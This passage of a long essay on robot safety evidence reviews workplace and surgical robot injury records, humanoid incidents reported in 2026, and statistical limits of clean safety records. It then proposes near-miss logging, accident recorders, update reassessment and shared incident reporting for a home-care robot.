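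Researchers at the same institute, NIOSH, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more than Layne found, over a period two years shorter. The gap probably reflects different definitions of a robot, and Layne thinks his search missed some cases.

The main US data on severe injuries come from reports that employers send to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in the reports from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, mostly resulting in broken legs and feet.

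These reports cover only amputations, the loss of an eye and hospital admissions. They don't include a worker who is treated in hospital for a broken wrist and sent home the same day. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* explains that the reports also leave out 22 of 54 states and territories, because those 22 run their own schemes. Michigan is one of them, although it and Ohio had the most deaths in Layne's count.

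Compensation claims include less serious injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts. Claims fell by 51% over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they lacked the reliable employee numbers needed to calculate a claim rate, and the last year was 2020, when the pandemic closed many factories.

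Manufacturers of surgical robots must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about malfunctions that could cause serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016) counted 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as pieces of an instrument breaking off inside the patient. A report of a death doesn't mean the robot caused it, since the operation itself may have. Surgeons controlled these robots, so the figures are weak evidence about machines that make their own decisions.

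Maintenance remains dangerous. In April 2025 a robot arm crushed Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, while he was repairing a machine at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA* reports that his widow's lawsuit alleges an electronic bypass of a safety mechanism let him work on the machine while the arm could still move. The machine's supplier blames Stellantis's working procedures. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a 2019 case in which a worker went into a machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door, an action that normally allows the machine to run.

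The home robot will need maintenance too, and the person doing it may be a relative rather than a trained technician. If that person reaches into the elbow to free a trapped sleeve, the robot should stay off, even after the sleeve comes loose, until someone standing clear of it presses a button.

Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues report an accident caused by an attack or a learned model, but neither study classified accidents in a way that would reveal one. Layne also notes that most of his cases seemed to involve traditional industrial robots. These records are therefore good evidence about maintenance, but they are of little use for judging the dangers of attacks and learned models.

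### The humanoid incidents of 2026

In June 2026 a Unitree G1 humanoid in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. He wasn't seriously hurt, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) adds that his parents said staff were controlling the robot.

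Earlier in the year, a humanoid robot began moving erratically during a Disney event at a California restaurant, and people had to take it away. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a November round-up, lists this incident and one in China, where a G1 turned unexpectedly towards its audience. The G1's outstretched arm hit one child in the face and brushed another child's face.

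In mid-2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots, according to Mint. The later reports don't contradict them. In September, a robot kicked its developer during a demonstration in China but didn't injure him, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a humanoid kicked out at a customer who had pushed it, and employees had to restrain the robot.

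Adevărul points out that the Saratov video doesn't show the robot deciding to attack. A programmed routine, a reaction to the push or a person with a remote control could each explain what the video shows. None of these reports establishes that an intruder or a learned model's bad decision caused an incident, but without the robots' internal records, outsiders can't rule out either cause.

The boy in Xinjiang was within reach of a robot that was performing kicks. A barrier a few metres from the robot would have protected him whether the cause was a programming fault, an operator's mistake or an attack. The G1 weighs only 35 kg, and an 80 kg robot moving at the same speed would have more than twice the kinetic energy.

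### How little a clean record proves

The safety case used the 3/n rule to judge the trial in 100 homes. The rule assumes that injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = 3.0 ÷ n

If the roughly 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 each ran for 1,000 hours, or 7 million hours in total, without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate of serious injuries could still be as high as 4.3 per 10 million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 home robots, active for a combined 20 million hours a year, would seriously injure nearly nine people annually.

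The whole home fleet would need to run for 30 million hours, or 18 months, without a serious injury to show that the rate is below one per 10 million hours. A single serious injury in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

The 1,000 hours are invented, and the number of robots is uncertain. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* puts worldwide humanoid shipments in 2025 at about 17,000. The result also assumes that somebody reports every serious injury and that the software stays the same. The table shows how the result changes when these inputs change.

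| Assumption | Upper bound per million hours | Possible serious injuries a year in the home fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 robots, full reporting, unchanged software | 0.43 | 9 |
| 17,000 robots instead of 7,000 | 0.18 | 4 |
| Only one serious injury in four becomes known | 1.7 | 34 |
| A monthly update, so only a twelfth of the hours count | 5.1 | 103 |
| Partial reporting and monthly updates together | 21 | 411 |

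The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because a new version usually resembles the old one. But an engineer needs a reason to count the old version's hours toward the new one. The engineer can count the brakes' hours if the update doesn't touch the brakes, but can't automatically do the same for the learned model.

Calculation can't correct a robot's safety record for differences between the conditions where it was collected and those where the robot will be used. Many humanoids have worked in laboratories or, like Agility's, inside a cage. A clean record from behind Plexiglas is weak evidence that a robot is safe close to people, and even weaker evidence that it can safely steady a frail woman.

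### Why self-driving cars have better evidence

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is much stronger evidence than the humanoids' record, but not mainly because of the distance. If the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove for about 18 million hours, less than three times the total assumed for humanoids.

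The bigger advantage is that crashes are recorded. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Before that, it received limited and inconsistent notifications. Waymo also knows how far its cars have driven, and police and insurance data show how often people crash on similar roads. Waymo can therefore estimate its cars' crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

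The comparison is still imprecise because deaths are rare. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over this distance. A good average can also hide a specific fault. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) notes that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June after a software problem made them ignore road-closure signs.

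Home care has no obvious unit of exposure comparable to the mile. Suppose the robot cuts the woman's risk of falling on each attempt to stand by 20%, but she now stands up 15 times a day instead of 10 because she has help. Her falls per year would rise by 20%, though she may still be better off because moving more keeps her stronger. Both figures are accurate, so the manufacturer could advertise the lower risk per attempt while a critic cites the increase in yearly falls.

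There is also no benchmark for how safely people do the same job. Nobody records how often a daughter loses her grip while helping her mother up, and many people who buy a robot will have had no helper at all. More than a quarter of older Americans report a fall each year, so over 2,500 people in 10,000 such homes would probably fall even without a robot. Counting falls in homes with robots therefore won't show how many the robots caused or prevented.

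A waiting list could provide a comparison group. If the manufacturer can't deliver every robot at once, it can choose the delivery order at random and follow the people still waiting. They are similar to the first users and want the same product, so a difference in falls is more likely to come from the robot. The manufacturer should arrange this before the first delivery, because no one will be left to compare against once everyone has a robot.

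### Learning from near misses

Serious injuries should be too rare to give an early warning, so the manufacturer needs to log near misses. For the home robot, these could include:

- a stop that leaves less than 10 cm between the robot and a person
- unexpected contact, even well below the force limit
- a lean on the arm before it has locked
- a command that the safety filter had to change sharply
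- a press of the stop button by anyone in the house

Suppose the fleet of 10,000 has 200 such events a week. The manufacturer sends an update to 100 robots first and expects about two events among them in the following week. If the update made no difference, the chance of six or more events would be under 2%, so if six occur, the manufacturer should hold the update back from the other robots and investigate. This warning would come within a week, whereas a change in the number of broken hips could take years to detect.

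A count may be low because the nephew has covered a sensor or an update has stopped the robot from recognising contact. The log also can't include dangers that the robot doesn't detect, such as the one it creates by tidying away the woman's stick. The woman and her carer therefore need an easy way to report problems themselves, preferably by telephoning a person.

The same records can be used to correct the original risk assessment. If the logs show that the woman spends 18 minutes a day near a full cup, rather than the 12 the assessor assumed, the function that limits the hand's tilt needs level e instead of d. The manufacturer then has to improve the function or let the robot carry only sealed mugs.

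### Recording decisions and reassessing updates

To explain an accident, investigators need to know what the robot detected and why it moved. *Time for Black-Box Recorders in Vehicles and Robots?* (McKendrick, 2022) describes a proposal to give robots recorders like those in aircraft. The home robot's recorder could store the last minute of sensor readings, the instruction, the model's output, any change the safety filter made and the software version. It should also record whether a person was steering the robot, which remains unclear in the Saratov case.

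Such a recorder could become a surveillance camera in the woman's bedroom. The robot can reduce this risk by overwriting the data continuously and saving the last minute only after an accident or near miss. It should keep the saved copy on board until she or someone she has chosen agrees to send it, unless the law requires the manufacturer to hand it over.

Every model update needs a new assessment, but the amount of testing can depend on the change. If engineers alter only the robot's voice, they can repeat the conversation tests and confirm that nothing else changed. If they retrain the movement model, they should repeat the tests for every task, including tests that reconstruct each past accident and near miss, in case an old fault has returned.

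The manufacturer should decide in advance what would make it suspend a task. For example, after one serious injury while a robot is steadying someone, the manufacturer could suspend that task across the fleet until investigators know the cause. Users would need warning and another source of help, since an abrupt suspension could leave someone who relies on the robot unable to get up.

### Making incidents count outside the company

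A regulator with reports from ten companies may see a pattern where one manufacturer sees a single strange accident, but the reports have to be comparable. Investigators in Washington State still search for robot injuries by keyword, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* says a standard classification would help. Suresh and colleagues suggest including the robot's model number. For a robot with a learned model, the report should also give the software version, the task, and whether an attack was suspected, ruled out or never investigated.

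To interpret a count of injuries, regulators also need to know how many hours the robots were used, and China may soon be able to supply that figure. Its new platform has given identity codes to more than 28,000 robots, according to Biometric Update, and can track them from production to recycling. It may also collect maintenance records and live data on joint wear and battery condition. These data could show how much each model is used and which parts fail. Regulators elsewhere could get the hours without collecting live data from private homes, because a monthly total for each model would be enough.

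The Machine Record, a privately run public register of incidents with commercial robots, is useful in the meantime. It links each case to a regulator's document, a court document or news reports. But because it depends on published documents, it will miss most minor injuries at home, so it can't provide an injury rate.

### Following effects that no injury register collects

In March 2026 a 70-year-old woman in Macau was looking at her phone when she noticed a humanoid robot right behind her. It never touched her, but the shock made her feel so unwell that she asked to go to hospital, where she stayed until early the next morning. According to Bug's *Policija u Macau privela*, a man was operating the robot as a test, and police warned him to take more care.

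None of the US workplace records would have included her, because she was a passer-by. The records show little psychological harm even among workers. In Ohio, only eight of the 1,516 diagnoses in robot-related claims were in the main group for mental and behavioural disorders. Ohio generally compensates a mental condition only if it follows a physical injury, so the low count isn't evidence that robots rarely distress people.

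Complaints can quickly reveal that a robot frightens people. In November 2026 a hospital in Nanjing removed a humanoid receptionist a day after a visitor posted about it online. According to Segye Ilbo's *마주친 사람마다 기겁…中 병원에 설치된 인간형 로봇, 하루 만에 철거*, the robot stood facing the top of an escalator, and its head drooped when it was switched off. The home robot's assessor should therefore look at the home robot switched off in a dark hallway, as the woman would see it on her way to the bathroom.

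Users who become dependent on the robot are unlikely to complain, because someone who prefers it to her friends may be satisfied with it. An independent interviewer could visit a sample of users before delivery, after three months and after a year, and ask whom they have seen, how they sleep and whether the robot frightens them. People on the waiting list should answer the same questions. The interviewer also needs to find those who sent the robot back, since a survey of current customers would leave out the people the robot upset most.
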